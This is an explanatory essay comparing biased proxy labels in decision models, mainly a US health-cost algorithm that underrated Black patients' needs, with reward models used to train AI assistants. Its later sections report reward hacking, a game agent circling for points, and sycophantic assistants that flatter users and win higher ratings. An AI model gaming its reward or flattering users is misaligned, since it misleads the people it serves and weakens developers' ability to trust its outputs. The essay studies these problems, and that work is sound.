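# Biased proxy labels in decision models as precedents for proxy misspecification in AI alignment

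## Labels, reward models and why the two are compared

A decision model is a statistical model whose predictions help an organization make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, which patient gets extra nursing, or which defendant stays in jail before trial. Developers train it on records of past cases, which rarely include the outcome the organization cares about. Hospitals want to know who will fall ill but have records of bills, and courts want to know who will commit a crime but have records of arrests. Researchers have shown that training on such a stand-in can produce large errors that affect particular groups, and they have found ways to measure the errors and correct some of them.

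Developers of AI assistants make a similar substitution. They want correct and useful answers, but they train the assistant with a reward model, a second model that scores answers and has usually learned to do so from people's choices between answers. People sometimes prefer a wrong answer that reads well. The experience with decision models may therefore be a precedent for reward models, though how good a precedent is open to dispute.

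### How labels become decisions

A bank that lends to households might have files on thousands of past borrowers, recording each borrower's income, debts, years in their current job, and whether they repaid. The repayment record is the label, the recorded value that a model learns to predict for each example. The bank's analysts choose a formula with adjustable weights and set the weights so that its predictions for past borrowers match the labels as closely as possible. For a new applicant, who has no label yet, the formula uses income, debts and job history to produce a score, such as a 7 percent chance of default. The bank then applies a cutoff, perhaps lending below 10 percent and refusing above it. Training determines the score, but the bank chooses the cutoff based on how much risk it will bear.

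Here the label is close to the intended target, which is whatever the people responsible want the model to predict or bring about. In other cases the label is further from the target and is plainly a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give the examples of arrests as a proxy for crime and medical spending as a proxy for medical need. Spending is also the proxy in the best-known case, the health-cost algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined in *Science*. They found that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

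Some writers would reserve the word "proxy" for labels that are a different kind of property from their target, as a cost is from an illness. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) distinguishes this narrow sense from a broad one that covers every measurement, since no measurement is identical with the thing measured. The broad sense is accurate but not very useful, because it doesn't distinguish the cases that a better choice of label could fix. The preference labels used to train reward models are proxies even in the narrow sense, because a rater's preference is a different kind of property from the correctness of an answer.

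A proxy does the most damage when its errors are systematic. Zanger-Tishler and co-authors define label bias as systematic error in measuring the outcome, and distinguish it from random noise. If a clerk mistypes one bill in fifty at random, the errors average out over enough records. Label bias differs between groups of people or kinds of case, and collecting more of the same records doesn't remove it. In their example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where the police patrol heavily. If neighborhood has little effect on behavior, that person has probably committed fewer offenses, because each offense there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Yet a model that predicts arrests using neighborhood as an input will assign that person the higher risk. Including neighborhood improves the model's predictions of arrests but makes it worse at predicting crime.

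### How a reward model is made and used

After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows such a model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produced the right name, then continued with scraps of web pages, including a passage on plant breeders' rights. Turning such a model into an assistant takes further training, but nobody can write down a formula for much of what people want from an answer. People can, however, compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on these comparisons.

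The standard method comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and first had them write example answers, then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these so that it would follow instructions.

Contractors first ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, from best to worst. Four ranked answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so the rankings produced a large amount of preference data, or records of which of two or more AI answers a rater judged better. The label for each pair is the answer the contractor ranked higher.

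Then they fitted scores. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. To connect these numbers to the recorded choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference. During fitting, the loss for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. The loss is about 0.31 if the rater picked A and about 1.31 if the rater picked B. Developers adjust the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all the pairs.

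*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward model training as logistic regression on differences in reward. Logistic regression is also the textbook method for the bank's problem. Statistically, a reward model resembles a credit score because both predict a recorded label from the features of a case. The text also calls the reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device." A score of 2.0 means nothing on its own, and the comparisons leave the score largely undetermined for answers unlike any in the preference data.

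InstructGPT's reward model fit its labels about as well as the contractors agreed with one another. Two contractors who compared the same answers agreed about 73 percent of the time. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose data they had learned from with 72 percent accuracy, and those of other contractors with just under 70 percent. These figures don't measure whether contractors' choices reflect what users need. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and that the labelers had to guess what the people who wrote the prompts wanted.

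Last, the team trained the policy, the AI model that learns to earn high scores from the reward model. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The roughly 31,000 prompts for this stage carried no human labels, and the reward model's scores replaced the contractors' judgments. To guard against overoptimization, which is training past the point where a higher score still brings a better answer, the team also subtracted a penalty when the policy drifted far from its starting point.

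The method worked, in that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85 percent of comparisons, and also preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers have since added other sources of reward. In the September 2026 edition of the book, Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training on "verifiable" rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. Many developers also use an AI model as a judge. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a proxy remains in every version, since an AI judge passes on its own blind spots and a checker that looks only at final answers gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

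The danger in training hard on any such score is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. A standard example comes from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials paid a bounty for rat tails, and residents cut off the tails and let the rats go. Tails would have been decent evidence of dead rats before the bounty, but they stopped being so once people were paid for them.

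### Who compares them, and for what purpose

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) make the broadest version of the comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They start from the economics of contracts, where an employer can never write a contract that covers every circumstance, and argue that a designer can never write a reward that does so either. They call an AI misaligned whenever it chooses its behavior by a reward that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. From this broad definition, they conclude that problems of fairness and bias in machine learning "are fundamentally alignment problems", and give the example of a hiring system that should distinguish between applicants by ability and not by gender or race. Putting these problems in one category is not evidence that a biased hiring model and a misbehaving AI agent fail in the same way, but it does give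 researchers a reason to check whether methods for one help with the other.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) cites the health-cost algorithm as evidence of specification gaming, in which behavior meets the literal wording of an objective but misses the intended outcome. The case is useful to the review because the algorithm was in real use and did harm, whereas most clear examples of specification gaming come from toy settings. In the most famous of these, OpenAI's agent in a boat-racing game circled through the same few targets for points and never finished the course. Hadshar notes that no example so far had been catastrophic, and finds the evidence for existential risk concerning but inconclusive.

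*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) classes the algorithm, the rat tails and the boat race together as "proxy gaming". It explains all three by Goodhart's law, which holds that the link between a proxy and what it stands for, such as cost and illness, tends to collapse when someone optimizes for the proxy.

*To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, a Brookings article by Obermeyer and his co-authors, likens algorithms to genies. In its example, a man wishes to be rich, and the genie starts calling him Rich. The comparison would also suit an essay on runaway AI, but the article is practical advice for regulators. It tells them to name the ideal target, find out what the algorithm actually predicts, and compare its scores with the ideal target for each group, which they can do without knowing how the algorithm works internally.

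Little work joins the two subjects. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) offers a partial explanation. It sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 into AI safety and AI ethics and found that more than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Because the study counts co-authors, it misses researchers who read the other field's work but don't write with anyone in it. Safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to trace it to the institutions and histories that produced the data. Both explanations fit the health-cost algorithm unusually well, because unequal spending in American health care made its objective wrong.

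### The doubt about the comparison

Before anyone trained the health-cost algorithm, less money had gone to Black patients than to equally sick white patients, and the algorithm reproduced that pattern. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes the fault as training on a mismeasured proxy, which can reproduce racial bias and scale it up. The algorithm predicted the wrong variable, but unlike an agent searching for loopholes, it did not invent patients who looked expensive or alter anyone's bills. The case is also not an example of Goodhart's law, because no regularity collapsed under pressure.

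Wang and colleagues use "reward misspecification" for a proxy that ranks outcomes in a different order from the true objective, and "reward hacking" for optimization that shifts a model toward outputs that raise the proxy while lowering the true objective. The health-cost algorithm is a clear case of misspecification. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls it gaming, which suggests a search that never took place. The distinction also matters for forecasting, because a perfect predictor of cost would be wrong about need only by the gap between the two, whereas an agent that searches for high scores may find wider gaps as it becomes more capable. That possibility is what worries people about advanced AI, and the health case provides no evidence about it.

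Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer a partial reply. They call a system "strongly strategic" if it might rewrite its own rewards or manipulate people, and "weakly strategic" if it merely does well by its stated reward while reducing human value. They expect weakly strategic behavior in any routine setting where the reward and human value diverge. The weaker definition is much easier to meet, but it is hard to see how a cost predictor meets it, since it takes no actions.

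But a reward model takes no actions either. Like the health algorithm, which fitted recorded costs, it fits recorded choices and can inherit bias from its labels. The search for high-scoring outputs begins when developers train a policy against the reward model. So the health-cost algorithm is more comparable to the reward model than to the policy. Claims about how a label goes wrong, how to detect it and how to replace it have a fair chance of applying to reward models, but claims about what a capable system will do with a flawed score need other evidence.

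The health-cost algorithm is a good first example because the data from that study include both the proxy and a measure of patients' actual health. Auditors first state the intended target and establish how the label misses it. They then work out how selection or training will affect the proxy. Next, they use an independent measure to compare cases with the same score. An independent measure is evidence about the target that neither comes from the proxy nor shares its main errors. If they find label bias, they change the labels and test again. For a reward model, the second test has to include a policy trained against the repaired scores.

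## The health-cost algorithm: how a biased label was found and replaced

Many American hospitals run care management programs that give patients with complex health needs attention from dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to rank patients by expected need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues cite an industry estimate that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. They examined one of the largest of these tools. Outside researchers seldom see more than a commercial product's outputs, but this team had the scores, the inputs, the label, and medical records of how the patients fared afterwards.

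### What the algorithm predicted

The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. All had insurance, about 71 percent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65. For each patient, the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, with age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. Its developers had deliberately left out race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

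Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent their primary care doctors background information and asked them to consider enrollment.

Ideally, a hospital would know how much each patient would gain from the program, but this is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the extra nursing. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most, and try to predict need instead. The developers used cost as a proxy for need. Obermeyer told a reporter for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost is attractive because it summarizes many health needs in one number, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. The study tested whether cost was a good proxy for need, but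 accepted the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs gain the most.

### Equal costs, unequal health

The researchers tested for calibration by group, the property that cases with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. For a score R and an outcome Y, it requires

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

where E stands for the average. The result depends on what the auditor uses for Y. The team ran the test with the following year's costs and again with the following year's health.

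The algorithm predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only costs would have found the algorithm accurate, with little or no racial bias.

The algorithm did badly on health. The team measured overall health by the number of active chronic conditions, a count that medical researchers often use. At the 97th percentile, where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent before rounding.

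A count of conditions treats mild and severe cases alike, so the team also compared laboratory and clinical measurements. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Extrapolating from clinical trials and long-term studies of other populations, the team calculated that gaps of this size imply differences in overall mortality of 7.6 percent for blood pressure and 30 percent for blood sugar. The team did not count deaths at this hospital. The researchers also checked whether the program itself had improved participants' health, which would have distorted the comparison, and ruled out a large effect.

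### Why an accuracy check missed it

Both results can be true because spending is unequal. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. When the team matched patients on their specific illnesses, the gap was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

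Obermeyer and colleagues could not establish the causes from their data, but they suggest two likely ones. Poor patients who have insurance may still lack transport, time off work or child care. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may have less trust in doctors. For the second, they cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

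Simple averages did not reveal the bias either. Black patients in the sample averaged 1.90 active chronic conditions and $8,442 a year in costs, compared with 1.20 conditions and $7,540 for white patients. The team's earlier conference abstract, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), separates the cost difference into two opposing effects: more disease raises Black patients' costs, and lower spending on the same diseases reduces them. Black patients made up 12 percent of the sample and held about 19 percent of the places in the program, but they were sick enough to warrant many more.

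Predicting cost more accurately would not have closed the health gap between Black and white patients with the same score. Suppose that each chronic illness adds k dollars to a year's costs, and that Black patients receive d dollars less care at every level of illness. White patients with an expected cost of s then have s/k illnesses on average, while Black patients with the same expected cost have (s + d)/k, a difference of d/k. With invented figures of $4,000 for k and $1,800 for d, Black patients would have 0.45 more illnesses than white patients at every score. This difference does not depend on the model's accuracy, so more data or a better method would not reduce it. Removing race from the inputs did not close the gap either, presumably because the previous year's treatments and costs already reflected the lower spending.

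Mullainathan and Obermeyer generalize this to mismeasured proxies, which they regard as a distinct source of algorithmic bias that is harder to detect. Developers usually check a model by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes. If the record is biased, a model that has learned the bias will match the record and appear accurate. The industry's most prominent comparison had this weakness, because the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including the one in the study, by how well they predicted cost.

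*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the health-cost case with the pulse oximeter, a device that estimates blood oxygen from light passing through a patient's skin. The oximeter measures the right quantity but is less accurate for Black patients, and comparing its readings with their true oxygen levels reveals the error. The same kind of check on the cost algorithm, comparing its predictions with true costs, revealed no bias. To find the bias, someone first had to state that the intended target was health and then measure it.

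The same limit applies to a reward model's accuracy on preference data. A reward model that had learned its raters' tendency to favor confident wrong answers would score higher on that measure.

### The simulated change in who gets help

To estimate how much the bias mattered to patients, the researchers simulated a ranking with no racial gap in health at the cutoff. They compared a white patient just above the cutoff with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

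The figure measures the size of the problem, but it is a poor forecast of what a repaired algorithm would achieve. The swaps relied on patients' recorded health in the year the algorithm was predicting, which no algorithm has in advance. They also ran in only one direction, so a very sick white patient below the cutoff never gained a place. And the result seems sensitive to the details of the procedure, since Mullainathan's lecture slides, *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, give a smaller increase for the same kind of swap, from 17.7 to 36.1 percent, though that is still a doubling.

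### Three labels, one set of records

As a more realistic test, the team trained three new models using the same records and training method, again excluding race, and changed only the label. The first predicted total cost. The second predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted health, measured as the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The team trained each model on a random two-thirds of the records and tested it on the remaining third.

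The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. The middle columns give these patients' percentage share of all costs or conditions in the test records.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
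| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what it had been trained to predict, but the differences were modest, and a buyer could have defended choosing any of the three. Yet the Black share of the group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that fixing this kind of bias requires better labels rather than a new statistical technique for removing the influence of race. Producing those labels takes medical knowledge and a good deal of trial and error.

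The right baseline for the new label's 26.7 percent Black share is the experimental cost model's 14.1 percent, not the commercial product's 17.7 percent, because the team fitted the experimental model to this hospital's own patients. The new label's share was still far below the simulated 46.5 percent, because a model has to predict next year's illness from last year's claims, whereas the simulation used the actual illness data.

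### Diagnoses depend on access too

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It includes only illnesses that have been diagnosed and recorded, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor may look healthier than they are. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) raises the same problem for models of diabetes risk, where the data show reported diagnoses, not the disease itself. If the errors in that label are correlated with one of the model's inputs, its prediction errors can be too.

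In the playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues class billing codes for new disease as a label with a high risk of bias, because the chance that a sick person receives the code varies with the doctor, the hospital's billing practices and the patient's insurance. They write that chronic conditions and laboratory values contain far less bias than costs but still some, since even blood pressure is missing for people who never come in. They advise using several measures with different weaknesses and checking whether the measures agree, as they did in the original study.

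If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, then the 4.8 conditions at the automatic cutoff are an undercount, and the true gap in health is wider than 26.3 percent. The finding of bias would be weakened only if hospitals recorded more illness in Black patients than in equally sick white patients. That is possible, since Black patients in the sample had more emergency visits and hospital stays, where staff record diagnoses. But they also had fewer outpatient visits, and the laboratory results make overcounting an unlikely explanation for the gap, because measurements such as blood sugar do not depend on how staff fill in the chart.

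The objection applies more strongly to the repair. A model that learns from recorded conditions will rank undiagnosed patients too low, much as the cost model ranked undertreated patients too low. The 26.7 percent may therefore still be lower than equal treatment of equal need would produce.

One health organization that worked with the playbook's team ran into this problem when it wanted to offer diet and exercise programs to people with poorly controlled diabetes. The usual approach is to train a model on all patients to predict who will have a high HbA1c result, which treats untested patients as if their results were normal. The organization instead trained its model only on patients who had taken the test, then applied it to everyone. It planned to send home testing kits to the highest-risk patients who had never been tested. In early results, the patients the model identified were disproportionately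 patients of color and residents of lower-income neighborhoods. Such a model could still be wrong about people who avoid doctors, if they differ from tested patients in ways the records don't show, but the kits would reveal the mistake.

### The manufacturer's repair and what became of it

The researchers had no contact with the algorithm's manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. When they shared their findings, the company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and got the same result. By the company's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same risk scores.

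The two sides then worked on a repair together. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process, but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. Unsurprisingly, some of the gap remained, since the index still included cost. The 84 percent figure is based on recorded chronic conditions, so any flaw in that count also affects it.

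All of these improvements were measured on past records. The 46.5 percent came from swapping patients in one hospital's data, the 26.7 percent from a model that the researchers tested on held-out patients from the same hospital, and the 84 percent from the company's historical files. When the paper appeared in October 2019, the researchers still hoped to bring the improvements into a future version of the product.

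Officials reacted quickly. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the parent company that month, telling it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to two federal agencies and five of the largest health companies, according to *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, published by Wyden's office.

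More than four years later, at a Senate Finance Committee hearing in February 2024, Obermeyer said he had worked unpaid with the company's technical staff to rebuild the algorithm, and that the new version was much less biased. He told the senators it was "not totally clear" whether the company was now selling the rebuilt version or the original (Senate Finance Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, printed hearing record, 2026).

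Obermeyer was more pessimistic about the industry. His written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), stated that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied remained in use. Under questioning, he explained that no company had publicly disavowed such algorithms and that he had seen no evidence of their withdrawal. He was inferring continued use from a lack of evidence of change, though he was well placed to hear of one. Senator Wyden suggested that 100 million patients were still affected, but he got that number by rough subtraction, and Obermeyer did not endorse it.

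### Whether cost was what the buyers wanted

The paper did not name the product. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identified it as Impact Pro, from Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. The company responded that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do."

This has some merit. Hospitals had begun buying such tools to cope with new insurance contracts that made them bear part of the financial risk of their patients' care, so they had good reason to want cost forecasts. The research team had conceded this in its conference abstract, which describes cost as "appropriately optimized" from the private point of view and places the conflict between that view and society's interest in health. If the buyer's intended target was spending, the algorithm had no label bias.

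But the hospital was using the scores to hand out extra care, and total cost is a questionable label for that purpose even on financial grounds. Care management raises spending on primary care and help at home, and any savings come from preventing the crises that put people in hospital. A hospital that cared only about money should therefore have looked for avoidable costs. The model trained on total cost found 18.7 percent of them, compared with 21.5 percent for the model trained on avoidable cost. The chronic-conditions model found 18.2 percent, so on this measure choosing patients by health would have been almost as good as choosing them by total cost.

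UnitedHealth also argued in its defense that the score was only one of many pieces of information, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. In the same article, industry analyst Cynthia Burghard asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital had used it.

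The study recorded who actually entered the program, and 19.2 percent of those patients were Black. It estimated that the figure would have been 18.3 percent if doctors had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If doctors had instead chosen the patients with the worst predicted health from the same groups, it would have been 26.9 percent. The doctors' knowledge may have helped individual patients, but it corrected very little of the bias.

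Obermeyer told the Senate that many developers describe cost predictors as measuring "health risks" or "health needs", and he wanted Congress to forbid this. A hospital that knows it is buying a spending forecast can decide how far to rely on it when choosing patients for extra nursing. The label in this study recorded spending almost exactly, but it understated need by about $1,800 a year for a Black patient compared with a white patient who had the same number of illnesses.

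## Stating the intended target and how the label misses it

Researchers found the bias in the health-cost algorithm because they had first established that the hospital wanted the scores to identify the patients who most needed help. An auditor of any proxy starts the same way, by writing the intended target next to the label and noting who chose the label and why.

| System | Intended target | Label | Who chose the label, and why |
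|---|---|---|---|
| Care program | How much a patient would gain from extra care or, failing that, how sick the patient will be | Total medical cost in the following year | The software's developers, because most health datasets include costs |
| Pretrial risk score | Whether a defendant would commit a crime or miss a court date if released | A new arrest or a missed court date | The tool's developers, because police and courts already record both |
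| Chat assistant | A correct and useful answer | Which of two answers a rater preferred | The AI developer, because people can compare answers even when nobody can write a formula for a good one |

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes the pretrial target as the risk that a defendant will commit a crime or fail to appear in court. Courts know who missed a hearing, but nobody observes every crime, so developers use arrests or crime reports instead, which over-policing inflates for Black people. Combining the two outcomes in a single score also means a judge can't tell which one is likely. The difference matters because help with getting to court might be enough for a defendant who would otherwise miss a hearing.

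One way to find the gap between target and label is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues devised for child welfare screening. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, recommend it for proxy labels generally. The auditor imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what would still be wrong. A perfect predictor of cost would still rank undertreated patients too low. A perfect predictor of arrests would still give higher scores to people in heavily patrolled neighborhoods than to people elsewhere who behave the same way. A perfect predictor of raters' choices would rank a confident wrong answer above a correct one whenever the raters preferred it.

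### Whose view of an answer counts

The target "a correct and useful answer" doesn't specify who decides what is useful. Suppose a woman has quarreled with her sister and asks an assistant to write her a furious message. A contractor comparing two drafts may pick the more fluent and sympathetic one. The woman wants something she can send at once, but a week later she may wish she hadn't sent it. The developer's written principles might require the assistant to write the message but mention the likely consequences. A developer could adopt any of these four standards as the target, and they would lead to different answers. Contractor preference data show only what contractors approve of, while user ratings are a closer measure of what users want now.

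People can approve of answers that don't benefit them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants on sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. Participants rated these answers higher in quality, had more trust in the model that gave them, and were more willing to use it again. According to the paper, such validation may erode people's judgment and make them less inclined to act for the good of others. The paper also found that, across 11 leading models, assistants endorsed users' actions 50 percent more than humans did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone.

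Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs of the same split in real use. They used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or take over decisions that should reflect the user's values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

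Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." But regret is an incomplete measure of harm, because most users who acted on a false belief that the assistant had confirmed kept believing it. The ratings are also limited, because they come only from users who chose to give them, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high approval may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else.

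If the target is users' later benefit, someone has to decide what benefits them. Sharma and colleagues would leave that to the user, arguing that even a well-intentioned assistant risks disempowering people if it substitutes its values for theirs. Developers can instead rely on written principles, known as model specifications or constitutions, which they already use to generate training data. Such a document at least states a target, but a contractor or an AI model still has to judge whether an answer satisfies it, and that judgment is another proxy.

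### Who picks the proxy, and why

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives an unusually close account of a team choosing a proxy. One of the two researchers spent six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans and sold these "leads" to dealers. CarCorp's managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

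The team decided that a good lead was one a dealer could finance. Dealers had different standards, so the team planned to match each lead with the dealer most likely to approve it. Few dealers shared their decisions, however, so the team turned to credit scores. It had scores for only about a tenth of its leads. These were overlapping ranges from several suppliers, because the law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores without each person's consent. Market research and beliefs within the company suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval, so the team used whether a lead scored above 500 as the label. The models did slightly better than chance at best, and the company halted the project.

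By then the team was using a credit score to stand for a dealer's decision, which stood for whether a person could get a loan, which stood for the quality of the lead. Passi and Barocas call this a "chain of proxies." The staff never explicitly debated its ethical implications. Their choice of proxies depended mostly on what data they had, how much more data would cost, and what a model could predict.

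*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists in health care and education. They wanted a label to be valid, meaning that it captured the concept they cared about, but also predictable, simple, cheap, and usable at other sites. They tended to be flexible about validity and stricter about the rest. One would proceed with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a standard measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance. Another set out to predict heart complications of diabetes, found them too hard to predict, and switched to kidney complications. That project was only a demonstration of a method, and the interviewee would have been more careful in a clinic. The interviews show a pressure toward labels that are easy to predict, though 15 are too few to show how common such switches are.

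Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues suggest that accuracy is held to a firmer standard than validity because accuracy is a single number, while assessing validity takes several kinds of evidence. A reward model's accuracy on preference data is also a single number, and the data are convenient to collect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that developers often gather preference data opportunistically, from users who write the prompts and then rate the answers.

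### Five kinds of error

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues sort the errors in proxy labels into five kinds: measurement error, intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding. Their framework covers models that support human decisions and leaves out text generation and reinforcement learning, so applying it to reward models goes beyond its scope. They hold that only measurement error affects labels supplied by human annotators. The other four arise when a past decision, such as granting bail, affects the outcome used as the label, and an annotator's verdict doesn't depend on any such decision.

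Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and the two answers as a treatment given to the rater, and the rater's choice as the outcome. Seen this way, preference data have close counterparts to most of the other four errors, in addition to the one they would have by that rule.

Measurement error here means label bias, and it applies directly to preference data. When a rater picks the more flattering answer, the label records a real preference but not the quality of the answer.

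Intervention effects occur when a past decision changes the outcome. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues describe a hospital readmission model that learned to treat patients with asthma as low risk. Hospitals had been more likely to put these patients in intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk. A hospital that trusted the model and gave them less care would have removed the treatment that lowered their risk. Preference data from paid raters have no real counterpart to this effect, because a rater's choice between two fixed answers doesn't change with how the developer later uses it.

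A model might influence the user ratings that serve as labels for the next one, for example if months of flattery teach regular users to expect it. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the cause was the models, users' growing trust in AI, or a change in who was giving feedback.

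Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for some cases. Courts see new arrests only among the defendants they release, and lenders see defaults only among the applicants they accept. In preference data, choices exist only for the pairs of answers that someone saw, and often only one person rated each pair. A developer can fill in missing labels more easily than a court can, because the developer can pay a rater to compare any two answers, while the court would have to release people it considers dangerous. However, raters cannot supply the missing record of what would have benefited a user later.

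Selection bias arises when past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so some groups are over- or underrepresented in the records. Models that predict re-arrest, for example, do worse for groups that judges have often denied bail. The prompts and answers in preference data are not a random sample either. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of questions about work, which tend to draw formal answers. If raters never see an informal answer to such a question, we cannot tell from the data whether they would have liked it.

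Confounding occurs when something missing from the data influenced both the past decision and the outcome. For example, a doctor may choose a treatment based on a test result that the model never receives, and that result may also indicate how the patient will fare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a similar example for reward models, in which medical experts ask specialized questions and prefer answers full of jargon. If the data don't identify the experts, a reward model may learn that people with medical questions like jargon, and a policy trained with it may then use jargon with a frightened patient. Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove the confounding. But experts and patients would still want different answers, and a reward model trained on their average preference may serve some of them badly.

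Missing information can also cause problems when no past decision is involved. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) considers a reward model whose inputs omit some of the features people care about. The model may still predict held-out comparisons almost perfectly by relying on other features that correlate with the missing ones. The error becomes visible only when another model trained on the reward behaves in ways that break the correlation.

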